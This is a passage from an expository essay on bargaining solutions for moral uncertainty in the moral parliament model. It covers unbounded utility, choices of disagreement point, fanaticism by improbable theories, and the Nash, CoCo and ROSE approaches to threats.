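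Both calculations are correct, but they differ in what happens to delegate 1's gain. Under the capped solutions, that gain is always half the limit M, and delegate 2 always gives up half of its own possible gain in return. For example, the solution at M = 1,000 is (500, 0.5). Once an option worth 500,000 is available, the delegates could have (500, 0.999) instead, so the earlier solution is a poor agreement in the larger problem. The same is true of the next solution when the limit rises again.

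Settling for a product that is "high enough" does not help either, because it leaves how delegate 2 should fare almost undetermined. If option n has a fixed probability q and A has the rest, the product is q(1 − q)n, which grows without limit as n increases, for any q strictly between 0 and 1. With n at about 101 million, the delegates could get a product of about one million by choosing q = 0.01, which leaves delegate 2 with 0.99, or q = 0.99, which leaves it with 0.01.

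How much an unlimited delegate takes depends on the order in which one takes the limits, and neither solution includes a rule for choosing that order. It would therefore be wrong to say without qualification that the delegate takes half, or that it takes almost nothing.

### Unbounded utility without bargaining

Some of this trouble arises even without bargaining. If delegate 1 were the only delegate and could choose any of the options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, it would have no best option. A person who holds a single moral theory with unbounded utility can face the same problem.

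The better-known difficulty is the St Petersburg game, the gamble described earlier with payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (2001), someone flips a fair coin until it comes up tails, and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The expected value is infinite because each possible length of the game adds one dollar to it. Yet three times out of four the player wins no more than $4. A later entry with the same title calls it absurd that a rational person should pay millions to play. It describes the game as a counterexample to maximising expected value rather than a strict paradox, since no formal contradiction follows from it.

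The mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli replied that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. With a logarithmic utility for money, the game has a modest value. But the entry *St. Petersburg paradox* credits Karl Menger with observing that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back for any unbounded utility function. For logarithmic utility, a prize of e raised to the power 2ⁿ is enough, because its utility is 2ⁿ.

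If such a gamble is available, any positive chance of it, even one in a trillion, gives delegate 1 infinite expected utility. Delegate 2 wants that chance to be as small as possible, but if it is zero, delegate 1 gets nothing from the gamble. There is no smallest positive chance, so the delegates again have no best agreement.

Unbounded utility does lead to a contradiction if we add a further principle about lotteries, a form of dominance. Under this principle, replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better. Suppose there are prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with each prize after the second worth three times the one before. Lottery L gives these prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on.

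Replacing each prize in L with a coin toss between the next prize up and the prize worth 0 is always an improvement. For example, a prize of 3 becomes an even chance of 9 or 0, worth 4.5. The new lottery gives 1 in half of the cases where L would have given 0, so with probability 1/4. It gives 3 in half of the cases where L would have given 1, so with probability 1/8, and so on. It gives 0 with the remaining probability of 1/2. These are the probabilities in L, so the new lottery is L itself, and dominance implies that L is better than L.

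One can avoid the contradiction by rejecting dominance for infinite lotteries, by refusing to compare lotteries of infinite value, or by accepting that utility is bounded. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference imply that utility is bounded. Peter Fishburn, who published the proof, credited Savage with its main idea. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which cover lotteries with finitely many outcomes, allow unbounded utility.

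The bargaining solutions fail even though each lottery in the example has only two possible outcomes and a finite expected value for both delegates. They fail because there are infinitely many such lotteries, with no limit on their value to delegate 1. A remedy for the St Petersburg game therefore may not work for the bargain.

### Capping the utility function

The most direct fix is to cap delegate 1's utility. If every payoff above M counts as M, the problem has a solution under both rules and the floors apply again. The table shows delegate 2's utility, which depends on the cap only up to M = 90.

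The solution still depends on the choice of cap if we use a smoother one. Suppose we replace delegate 1's utility u with u / (u + c), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and equals 1/2 when u = c. The compromise is then worth 9 / (9 + c) to delegate 1, as if M were 9 + c in the original example. With c = 3, the Nash solution gives delegate 2 a utility of 0.9. With c = 41, it gives 0.55 (or gets as close to this as we like, since no actual option is worth exactly 1 to delegate 1). Scale invariance cannot help us choose c, because changing c changes delegate 1's preferences over lotteries, not just the units of its utility.

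If a moral theory says that the value of additional lives levels off, then c is already part of the theory and there is nothing to fix. But capping total utilitarianism replaces it with a different theory that is easier to bargain with. With a cap of 1,000, for example, the delegate would prefer a guaranteed 1,000 happy lives to a 99.9999% chance of a billion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism has to be "timid" in roughly this way. Some people may find that acceptable, but a committed total utilitarian would not think the delegate represented their view.

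### Limiting the lotteries

Without lotteries, the Nash product is 8.1 for the compromise and zero for A and every option (n, 0). The compromise therefore wins for every value of n, and the Nash solution exists even though delegate 1's payoffs have no limit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is still undefined, because the ideal point is infinite. The Nash solution would also fail if option n were worth (n, 0.1) instead of (n, 0), because its product would be n/10, which has no maximum.

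Banning lotteries also removes the floor, because the floor depends on the feasible set being convex. If the list of options ended at M = 1,000, delegate 1 would get 9, less than 1% of its greatest possible gain, whereas a coin toss would have given it half. The ban seems hard to justify, since anyone can toss a coin and most real options have uncertain results anyway.

A milder restriction allows only lotteries with finite expected utility. This excludes the St Petersburg game and may be enough for a single agent with only a few options. It does not help with the bargain, because a lottery with a 1/√n chance of n has finite expected utility and is still allowed.

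The bargain needs a single limit that applies to all the available options. Such a limit might come from facts about the world. Suppose every project with a possible payoff of n either produces it or fails completely, and its chance of success is never more than K/n. Then no project is worth more than K to delegate 1, even though the delegate's utility function is still unbounded, and the solutions are those for a limit of K. The condition that a project produces n or fails completely is important. In the St Petersburg game, every prize n has a chance of exactly 1/n, so each prize taken alone is worth only 1, but a single gamble includes all of them, so its expected value is infinite.

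This seems better than capping utility, because it leaves the delegate's values unchanged and replaces an arbitrary number with an empirical claim. That claim may still be hard to support. If we cannot tell from the evidence whether K is 12 or 50, we cannot tell whether the Nash solution should give 0.90 or 0.55 to delegate 2.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli suggested that people neglect very unlikely events, according to *St. Petersburg paradox*. If a player ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a thousand, only the outcomes where the St Petersburg game ends within nine tosses count, and the game is worth $9.

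The same policy of ignoring small probabilities does not give this bargain a solution. The delegates can choose option n with a probability of one in a thousand, which they do not ignore, and make n as large as they like. Delegate 1's expected gain is then n/1,000 and delegate 2's is 0.999. The product of these gains still has no maximum, because a threshold on probabilities only stops the delegates from making the chance of B ever smaller and does not limit the payoff.

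The policy also has odd effects on ordinary choices. Suppose a ticket offers a 1 in 600 chance of a large prize. A person with this threshold takes the prize into account and might pay a substantial amount for the ticket. If a coin toss first decides whether they get the ticket or nothing, the chance falls to 1 in 1,200, and they would pay nothing for the toss, even though half the time it would give them a ticket they value.

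Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention Alan Hájek's proposal that a rational person may give zero probability to sufficiently outlandish possibilities. This could help the bargain if it excluded every payoff above some level, because the options' payoffs would then have an upper limit. One would still have to specify which possibilities are outlandish enough to exclude.

### Using a finite list of options

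In practice a person compares a short list of options. If every option has a finite expected utility for every delegate, the feasible set is bounded and closed, and both solutions exist except when a delegate cannot gain anything. No delegate has to change its utility function or its attitude to small probabilities. This guarantee fails if even one option has infinite expected utility, so the list must not include a St Petersburg game.

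The drawback is that the outcome may depend on how long somebody searched for options. Suppose B is worth 12 to delegate 1, and then somebody thinks of an option worth 50 to delegate 1 and 0 to delegate 2. Delegate 2's utility falls from 0.90 to 0.55 under Nash and from 0.78 to 0.52 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. If the new option had been worth 18 to delegate 1 instead of 50, the Nash solution would have stayed at the compromise, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given delegate 2 a utility of 0.64.

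One can check how much this dependence matters by working out the solution for several plausible values of M and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The dependence is also less troubling because the floor holds for every finite list, so at equal weights delegate 2 keeps at least half of its greatest possible gain however long the search continues. Once the list includes an option worth 90 or more to delegate 1, further discoveries of the same kind do not affect delegate 2's expected utility, but each one replaces B in the coin toss and so changes what the person might actually do.

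## How does the disagreement point change the outcome?

The examples in the last section measured every gain from (0, 0). A different disagreement point can change the result even if the delegates' preferences and options stay the same. The effect is easiest to see when the frontier is a straight line. Suppose two delegates' utilities on the frontier always add up to 1, and delegate 1's theory has credence p. The weighted Nash solution gives each delegate its disagreement utility and then divides what is left in proportion to credence:

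u₁ = d₁ + p(1 − d₁ − d₂).

At equal credences, raising d₁ by 0.1 raises delegate 1's utility by 0.05 and lowers delegate 2's by the same amount. A delegate that is content with the disagreement point therefore gets better terms. If there are only two options, the formula may give a utility outside the range they provide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the solution is then whichever option is closer.

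No fact settles what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining approach give satisfactory answers. It is therefore important to know how each candidate changes the outcome.

### The candidates compared

The example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme, allows a direct comparison. He is torn between two versions of utilitarianism. Delegate 1 represents the version on which all sentient animals matter, and delegate 2 the version on which only humans do. He has four applications.

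| Application | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also affects some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the credences are equal and making no grant is worth 0 to both delegates, the solutions depend on the disagreement point as follows.

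| Disagreement point | Utilities there | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | (−50, 0) | (10, 10) | (14.2, 9.2) |
| Anti-utopia, frontier only | (10, 0) | (15, 9) | (16.4, 6.4) |
| No grant | (0, 0) | (15, 9) | (15.7, 7.8) |
| Random dictator | (15, 5) | (16.1, 7) | (16.1, 7) |

Neither delegate wants the rat experiments, but if the anti-utopia point uses the worst utilities among all options, the application changes Abdullah's decision under the Nash solution from disease eradication to cash transfers. Measured from −50, delegate 1's gain is about 8% larger under eradication than under cash transfers (65 rather than 60), but delegate 2's is 10% smaller. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should choose as he would have if the application had never arrived, and they take this as a reason to use only the worst utilities on the frontier.

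Restricting the disagreement point to the frontier doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the migraine research turns out to be worth 10.1 to delegate 2, slightly more than cash transfers. It is now on the frontier because no other option is as good for delegate 2. The disagreement point falls to (−50, 0), and the Nash solution again switches to cash transfers. So a tiny change in the value of an option Abdullah would not fund in either case changes which grant he makes.

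At the random-dictator point, each delegate has an even chance of imposing its favourite, which is leaflets for delegate 1 and cash transfers for delegate 2. Dividing the budget equally between the delegates gives the same utilities if the value of each project rises in proportion to its funding. If a delegate has two equally good favourites that are not equally good for the other delegate, the random-dictator point is ambiguous until someone decides which one the delegate would pick.

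The status quo can mean doing nothing or, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, the option that is best on non-moral grounds. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested a typical person's life, which includes being kind to one's family, giving something to charity, telling white lies and not murdering anyone. No agreement could then be worse than such a life by any theory's standards, so any theory on which an ordinary life is nearly ideal would have a veto.

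The candidates also fail in different circumstances. The next table assumes that no option has infinite expected utility, but one delegate's attainable utilities may have no lower or no upper limit. If Abdullah has only a few options, each with finite expected utility, all the candidates are defined even if the delegates' utility functions are unbounded.

| Disagreement point | No lower limit | No upper limit |
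|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | Undefined | Defined |
| Anti-utopia, frontier only | Undefined if the frontier also has no lower limit | Defined if the frontier has any points |
| Random dictator | Defined if every delegate has a favourite | Undefined, because there is no favourite |
| Status quo | Defined | Defined |
| Own share of resources | Defined if every share has a best use | Undefined if one share can buy unlimited gains |
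| What each can secure alone | Undefined if the others can do unlimited harm | Undefined if a delegate can gain without limit alone |

The status quo is the most robust in this respect, since it requires only one finite number from each delegate. But a well-defined disagreement point does not guarantee a solution. The bargain with unlimited payoffs in the last section had no Nash solution, even though its disagreement point was (0, 0).

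### Remote worst cases

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users assign credences to several worldviews and see how various rules would divide a charitable budget. One of the tool's developers gave an example of how much the disagreement point matters. Worldview 1 gives weight to everyone's suffering in proportion to its amount, and worldview 2 gives weight to little beyond a local community. With the status quo as the disagreement point, option A is worth 2 to worldview 1 and 10 to worldview 2, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash bargaining selects the option with the larger product, which is B (24, against 20 for A).

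The worst possible outcome is 10,000 below the status quo for worldview 1 and 2 below it for worldview 2. If we measure gains from that outcome instead, option A is worth (10,002, 12) and option B is worth (10,004, 8). The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so the ranking reverses in favor of A.

Measured from the status quo, choosing B instead of A doubles worldview 1's gain. Measured from the worst case, it raises that gain by about 0.02%, while it still reduces worldview 2's gain by a third. Worldview 1 loses influence because its worst case is far worse than either option. Scale invariance does not prevent this, since dividing all of worldview 1's utilities by 10,000 leaves these percentages unchanged.

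A much less remote worst case would have the same effect. If lotteries are available and the disagreement point is the status quo, the Nash solution is B with probability 75% and A otherwise. If the disagreement point is the worst case, and worldview 2's is still 2 below the status quo, the Nash solution is A with certainty once worldview 1's is at least 4 below. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also moves towards A when worldview 1's worst case is 10,000 below the status quo, because every option then gives worldview 1 almost all of its greatest possible gain.

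Unlimited gains and unlimited losses therefore have opposite effects. In the last section, raising delegate 1's greatest possible gain eventually moved the outcome in its favour. Lowering a delegate's disagreement utility moves the outcome towards its rival's favourite option, and if that utility falls without limit, the delegate eventually has almost no influence.

The same thing happens when delegates divide a resource. Let delegate 1's utility equal the amount it holds, and let delegate 2's utility be the natural logarithm of its holding, which falls without limit as the holding approaches zero. They have one unit to share. Without an agreement, delegate 1 gets nothing and delegate 2 gets only a small amount δ. If delegate 2 receives y, its gain is log y − log δ, or log(y/δ), so the Nash solution maximises

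(1 − y) × log(y/δ).

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − y)/y = log(y/δ). The table shows delegate 2's share of the unit.

| Holding without agreement (δ) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.000001 | 8% | 14% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.4% | 1.8% |

If δ is zero, delegate 2's disagreement utility is minus infinity, any positive holding is an infinite gain, and neither solution is defined.

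"Fear of ruin", the measure used earlier to explain why caution weakens a bargainer, also explains this result. It comes from Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, who studied voters who set taxes by majority rule but keep a basic right that stops the majority from taking their income arbitrarily. Measured from a holding of δ instead of zero, a delegate's fear of ruin is

(u(y) − u(δ)) / u′(y),

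where u′(y) is the slope of its utility function. For delegate 2 this equals y × log(y/δ). With 0.24 of the unit, its fear of ruin is about 0.76 if δ is 0.01, which matches delegate 1's. If δ is 0.000001, it is about 2.97. Delegate 2 would then give up about 0.03 units to avoid a 1% risk of falling back to δ, compared with less than 0.01 before. Since the Nash solution equalises fear of ruin, delegate 2 has to give up resources until its fear is as low as delegate 1's.

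Fear of ruin is a disadvantage in bargaining because the fearful party can protect itself only by making concessions, but it is not a disadvantage in every dispute. Foncel and Treich describe a contest in which two parties convert resources into weapons and the loser gets nothing. The party with more fear of ruin invests more in weapons, and it is more likely to win if both sides' remaining resources contribute equally to the prize.

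A breakdown in bargaining cannot ruin a moral theory's delegate. The person who is unsure about morality will still choose one of the available options, which may not include the theory's remote worst case. It is hard to defend giving a theory less influence because it regards some imaginary disaster as extremely bad, especially if no option would lead to that disaster.

### When an improbable theory gets its way

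A low disagreement utility for a probable theory can also let an improbable theory control a decision. Suppose the options are X and Z. Delegate 1, whose theory has credence p₁, prefers X, and Delegate 2, whose theory has a much lower credence p₂, prefers Z. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the differences in the two delegates' utilities between X and Z, and let g₁ and g₂ be their gains over disagreement if Z is chosen.

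To see when the Nash solution chooses Z for certain, start there and shift a small probability ε to X. Delegate 1's gain rises by a proportion of εs₁/g₁, and delegate 2's falls by εs₂/g₂. Weighting these proportional changes by credence, the shift is not an improvement if p₂s₂/g₂ is at least as large as p₁s₁/g₁. Rearranging gives Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition (they state it as a strict inequality):

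p₂/p₁ ≥ (s₁/g₁) × (g₂/s₂).

At 1% credence, the left-hand side is 1/99. If delegate 2 values X and disagreement equally, then g₂ equals s₂, and the condition requires g₁ to be at least 99 times s₁. This means delegate 1's utility for Z must exceed its disagreement utility by at least 99 times the disputed gap. The requirement is stricter if delegate 2 prefers X to disagreement, and looser if it prefers disagreement to X.

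The improbable theory's influence grows steadily before it reaches that point. Suppose delegate 1's disagreement utility is below its utility for Z by k times the disputed gap, and delegate 2 again values X the same as disagreement. The probability of Z is then p₂(1 + k), up to a maximum of 1. If the improbable theory has 1% credence, the probability of Z is 1% when k is 0, 10% when k is 9, and 50% when k is 49.

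Suppose Heiyau, whose credence that insects are sentient was one in a million in the earlier example, could use her money to save 1,000 people or to relieve insect suffering. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point over these two options, she spends the money on insects with a probability of one in a million. But suppose the disagreement point is human extinction, which would leave insects as well off as if she helped people. According to the theory that only people matter, failing to agree would then lose about eight billion lives, eight million times the 1,000 lost if she spends the money on insects. The Nash solution is then to spend all her money on insects.

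The enormous number of insects doesn't affect this result, because it appears in both g₂ and s₂ and cancels out. The result depends on how badly the probable theory would do without agreement. The floor from the last section still holds, since saving no one gives that theory more than 99.9999% of its greatest possible gain over extinction, but this hardly reassures someone who is almost sure that only people matter.

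An improbable theory can also benefit if its own disagreement utility is high. Suppose delegate 2's disagreement utility is 90% of the way from its utility for X to its utility for Z, and delegate 1 prefers either option to disagreement. Delegate 2 will then accept only lotteries that give Z a probability of at least 90%, however low the credence in its theory. A status quo that happens to suit an improbable theory could have this effect. The random-dictator point does not, because with two opposed options it gives Z a probability equal to the credence in delegate 2's theory, and no other lottery is better for both delegates.

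Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether real cases meet their condition, partly because this depends on the choice of disagreement point. They also note that a weak bargaining position explains the result but doesn't make it less objectionable to people who dislike fanaticism. This seems right, and it is a strong reason not to use the worst conceivable outcome as the disagreement point.

### Giving each delegate its own share

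If the worldviews in the Moral Parliament Tool reach no agreement, each one spends a share of the budget, proportional to its credence, as it likes. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* defends this as a plausible model of an organisation whose departments control their own budgets, but considers it less suitable for a single person. It mentions that a person might instead be paralysed by indecision, which would give every worldview nothing, or might follow the most probable worldview, which would give the others strong reasons to cooperate.

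With budget shares as the disagreement point, bargains were fairly rare. Suppose two worldviews have $100 each and different favourite projects, but share a second choice. If neither values the other's favourite, each gets $100 worth of value by its own standards when they spend separately. If they pool their money, they spend $200 on the second choice, which each values at a fraction b as much per dollar as its favourite. Both gain only if 200b is more than 100, so the second choice has to be more than half as good as each favourite.

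Few projects meet this standard for worldviews that focus on different groups, such as animals, people alive today or future generations. Rethink Priorities tested the tool with a parliament based on a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which aims to use evidence to do the most good. The parliament divided money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks. Bargaining led to much the same allocation as letting each worldview spend its own share.

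Worldviews that work directly against each other have more to gain from bargaining. In Rethink Priorities' example, one worldview favours gun rights organisations and the other favours gun control. If they spend equal amounts and their donations cancel out, both would do better by giving to a charity that neither likes very much, even if each considers it less than half as good as its favourite would be without opposition.

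According to the developer who gave the example of remote worst cases, a neutral zero as the disagreement point produces more compromises, but many of the bargainers would rather have their own slice of the budget. If returns are constant and a worldview places no value on its rivals' projects, its own slice gives it exactly its credence weight times its greatest possible gain. The Nash solution from zero guarantees at least that much (the floor from the last section), so a worldview that prefers its own slice must have diminishing returns or benefit from its rivals' spending. The tool assumes by default that value rises with the square root of funding, so a worldview with only one project to fund gets half of its greatest possible gain from a quarter of the budget.

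The difference is much larger for a delegate that is easy to satisfy. In the earlier division of 100 units between a delegate with linear utility and one with utility 1 − exp(−y), the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero gave them about 95 and 5. If each instead starts with 50 units, they keep 50 each, because any transfer would make one of them worse off. The satiable delegate gets about 45 more units than before, but they add only about 1% of its greatest possible utility.

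The split stays even only if the delegates have nothing else to trade. Suppose they also disagree about a separate decision, which goes delegate 1's way unless they agree otherwise. Reversing it would lower delegate 1's utility by 1 and raise delegate 2's by 0.02. The Nash solution reverses the decision and leaves delegate 2 with only about 7.7 of its 50 units. Both delegates gain, but delegate 2 gives up most of its resources for a small benefit. Starting from equal shares thus protects a satiable delegate from losing resources without compensation, but does not ensure that it keeps them.

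### What each delegate can secure alone

Without an agreement, how well a delegate does depends on both its own share and the others' actions, which may help or harm it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this problem for distant agents who cannot communicate but might cooperate because they reason in similar ways. In one example, three parties can reach the following outcomes.

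| Arrangement | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues their own aims | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Parties 1 and 2 cooperate and leave out party 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All three cooperate | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The first row seems a natural disagreement point because no party could do better there by changing only its own action. The Nash solution from that point is (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone than acting alone. But parties 1 and 2 have no reason to accept it when they could get 8 each without party 3. Party 3's high disagreement utility comes mostly from side effects of the others' separate projects, which would disappear if those two worked together.

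Treutlein proposes setting each party's disagreement payoff to what it could secure if the others made whichever efficient agreements were worst for it. Harm that serves only as a threat does not count. In this example, the disagreement point is then (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11). Treutlein presents the proposal as a way to reach a solution that no group would want to leave, but parties 1 and 2 would still prefer 8 each. The new disagreement point does make (8, 8, 5) acceptable to party 3, although the Nash solution doesn't select it.

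The moral theories in one person's parliament cannot break away and act together, so this kind of instability matters less for them than for delegates who represent people or organisations with their own resources. For those delegates, the disagreement point should reflect which agreements smaller groups of them could make.

### Credence in the disagreement point or in the exponents

Credence can affect the outcome through the random-dictator point or through the exponents. The forum participants compared the two at 90% credence on a quarter disc, where the squares of the delegates' utilities add up to at most 1. An exact calculation gives the following results for this and other credences.

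| Credence in theory 1 | Equal bargaining from the random-dictator point | Credences as exponents, from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 80% | (0.905, 0.425) | (0.894, 0.447) |
| 90% | (0.957, 0.289) | (0.949, 0.316) |
| 99% | (0.996, 0.085) | (0.995, 0.100) |

Using the credences as exponents gives utilities of √p and √(1 − p), where p is the credence in theory 1. The forum's mistaken figure of (0.98, 0.16) is not on the frontier, because its squares add up to about 0.986 rather than 1. The less probable theory does slightly better with exponents at all three unequal credences in the table.

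The differences are small on the quarter disc but can be larger elsewhere. In the symmetrical example with a compromise worth 0.7 to each side, exponents give (0.85, 0.35) at 85% credence. Equal bargaining from the random-dictator point of (0.85, 0.15) gives about (0.89, 0.25), so the less probable theory gets over a quarter less utility than it does with exponents.

The choice also determines whether a lower or an upper limit on utility matters. With exponents, the person still needs a neutral disagreement point, and a remote worst case can weaken a theory however high its credence. The random-dictator point avoids worst cases that nobody would choose, but it rises with a delegate's greatest possible gain. In the last section's example, the options are worth (0, 1), (9, 0.9) and (M, 0). When M is 18, the Nash solution from (0, 0) gives delegate 2 a utility of 0.9. With equal credences, the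 random-dictator point is (9, 0.5), and the Nash solution from there is (11, 0.7), which lowers delegate 2's utility to 0.7. If M has no upper limit, delegate 1 has no favourite option to choose as dictator.

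## Can a delegate gain by threats or by misstating its utilities?

The solutions discussed so far take the disagreement point and the delegates' utilities as given. In real negotiations, a party may try to change the disagreement point by threatening to cause harm if talks fail, or it may misrepresent what it wants. A delegate can gain from either tactic under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and scale invariance protects against only one kind of misrepresentation.

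### Nash's model of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations in which threats matter. The model has two stages.

1. Each party commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. The utilities that would result are the **threat point**.
2. Knowing the threats, each party states how much utility it demands. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, they have to carry out their threats.

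The second stage alone could end in many different agreements, so Nash needed an argument for selecting the Nash solution measured from the threat point. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) work out an approach to this step that Nash suggested but did not pursue.

Suppose two delegates with equal weights divide 100 units, each unit is worth 1 to whoever holds it, and both get 0 without an agreement. They get 50 each. Now suppose delegate 1 commits to an action that would leave it with −10 and delegate 2 with −40 if they fail to agree. An agreement is worth 100 in total and the threat point is worth −50, so they share a gain of 150. Each gains 75 over the threat point, so delegate 1 gets 65 units and delegate 2 gets 35.

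In general, if the threat point is (t₁, t₂), delegate 1 gets

50 + (t₁ − t₂)/2

as long as this is between 0 and 100. A threat therefore pays if it would hurt the other delegate more than the one making it. Delegate 2 can respond in kind. If it commits to an action that would cost delegate 1 another 25 and itself another 5, the threat point is (−35, −45) and the split is 55 to 45.

If talks fail, delegate 1 would rather do nothing, which is worth 0, than carry out its threat, which is worth −10. The model therefore works only if something binds the delegate to its threat. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

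### Unlimited losses

The next table shows how many units delegate 1 gets, depending on how bad the threatened outcome is for delegate 2. Delegate 1's loss stays at 10.

| Delegate 2's utility if talks fail | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50 | 50 |
| −40 | 65 | 56 |
| −110 | 100 | 66 |
| −1,000 | 100 | 91 |
| −100,000 | 100 | 99.9 |

Under the Nash solution, delegate 2 gives up everything once the threat reaches −110. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, it gives up nearly everything, but only if the threat is much larger. If nothing could be worse for delegate 2 than −40, delegate 1 could never get more than 70 units, even if the threat didn't lower its own utility. A delegate whose utility has no lower limit isn't protected in this way.

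For example, delegate 2's theory might count every additional animal in pain as equally bad, while delegate 1's theory doesn't count animals at all. Delegate 1 could threaten to fund more and more factory farms. Each farm would cost delegate 1 some money, but it would pay nothing if the threat worked. But delegate 1 needs the means to carry out the threat, so a person with few options can threaten only limited harm, however bad delegate 2's theory says things could get.

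Weighting by credence makes it harder for an improbable theory's delegate to gain by threats, but does not rule it out. Suppose delegate 1's theory has 1% credence, so that it gets 1 of the 100 units without threats. If it threatens an action that would reduce its own utility by 10, it gains only if the action would reduce delegate 2's utility by more than 990. If the action would reduce delegate 2's utility by 10,890, delegate 1 gets all 100 units.

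Scale invariance doesn't help delegate 2 against the threat. The threat lowers delegate 2's utility for disagreement without changing its utility for any agreement, and changing the zero or unit of its utility scale can't have that effect.

### Ruling threats out

Bostrom stipulates that the delegates in the moral parliament do not blackmail one another. This is reasonable for imaginary negotiators, but it requires a definition of blackmail. Suppose that, without an agreement, delegate 1 would carry out its favourite project, which is worth 10 to it and −40 to delegate 2. Delegate 1 would do this even if delegate 2 did not exist, so it is not making a threat in the usual sense. The Nash solution still gives it 75 units, more than it got from the threat. The ban therefore protects delegate 2 from harm intended to extract concessions, but not from harm that is a side effect of what delegate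 1 wants anyway.

Delegates have no reason to make threats if the disagreement point is fixed in advance, for example at the status quo. The anti-utopia point over all options is a poor choice for this purpose because adding a bad option can move it, as adding migraine research did in Abdullah's case.

### The CoCo value

Another approach is to look for a solution that takes account of what each party could do alone without rewarding threats. The **CoCo value** (short for "cooperative-competitive value") takes account of what each could do alone but still rewards threats. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) defines it for two players who can pay each other, with all utilities measured in money. The definition splits each player's payoff into the average of the two payoffs and half the difference between them. The players cooperate to maximize the average, and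 then one pays the other according to how well each would do in a contest over the difference.

In one example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. If both choose the same place, they share the customers. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2.

| | Seller 2 at airport | Seller 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
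| Seller 1 at airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| Seller 1 at beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

The sellers earn the most together, $240, if seller 1 goes to the airport and seller 2 to the beach, so the cooperative part gives each $120. In the contest, seller 1 tries to maximise half the difference between its profit and seller 2's, and seller 2 tries to minimise it. Both go to the beach, where half the difference is −$25. The CoCo value is therefore $95 for seller 1 and $145 for seller 2. To reach it, seller 2 pays seller 1 $55 to go to the airport.

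Neither seller makes a threat it would regret, since each would earn more at the beach whatever the other did. But when the delegates divide 100 units, delegate 1 gains in the contest by threatening (−10, −40), which raises half the difference between their payoffs from 0 to 15. The CoCo value is then (65, 35), as in Nash's model. Kalai and Kalai note that when the players can make payments freely, the main solutions with variable threats all give the same result.

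They prove that for games without private information, the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies five axioms.

- **Efficiency:** the players achieve the highest possible total.
- **Shift invariance:** adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- **Monotonicity in actions:** losing a possible action never makes a player better off.
- **Payoff dominance:** a player who gets more than the other in every outcome doesn't end up with less.
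- **Invariance to redundant strategies:** removing an action that a player could replicate by randomising over others changes nothing.

If the players have private information, a sixth axiom requires that losing information never make a player better off. These axioms are attractive, but any solution that satisfies all of them rewards threats.

The CoCo value also requires a common scale, which money provides. In 1963, Harsanyi developed a version for games without payments that uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate between the players' utilities. In an ordinary bargaining problem, this version gives the Nash solution. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) introduces a similar decomposition for bargaining solutions and shows that Nash's is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies an axiom based on it. This may be a reason to prefer Nash to Kalai-Smorodinsky,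 but it doesn't protect anyone from threats.

### The ROSE value

The **ROSE value** ("random-order surplus extraction") is meant to remove the reward for threats. With two players who can pay each other, it works as follows.

1. A coin toss decides who goes first.
2. The first player chooses an action, assuming that the second will otherwise respond in its own interest. It pays the second just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead, and it chooses its action to keep as much as possible for itself.
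3. The second player offers the first the same amount in return for cooperating on the best outcome overall, and keeps the rest.
4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets in the two orders.

Suppose delegate 2 chooses between project X, worth (0, 60), and project Y, worth (40, 50). Delegate 1 can only offer payments. It has to pay 10 to make Y as good as X for delegate 2, so the ROSE value is (30, 60). Now suppose delegate 1 also has a button that destroys some of delegate 2's utility and leaves delegate 1's own utility unchanged.

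| What the button does | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| No button | (15, 75) | (30, 60) |
| Destroys 40, whatever delegate 2 chooses | (35, 55) | (30, 60) |
| Destroys 400, whatever delegate 2 chooses | (215, −125) | (30, 60) |
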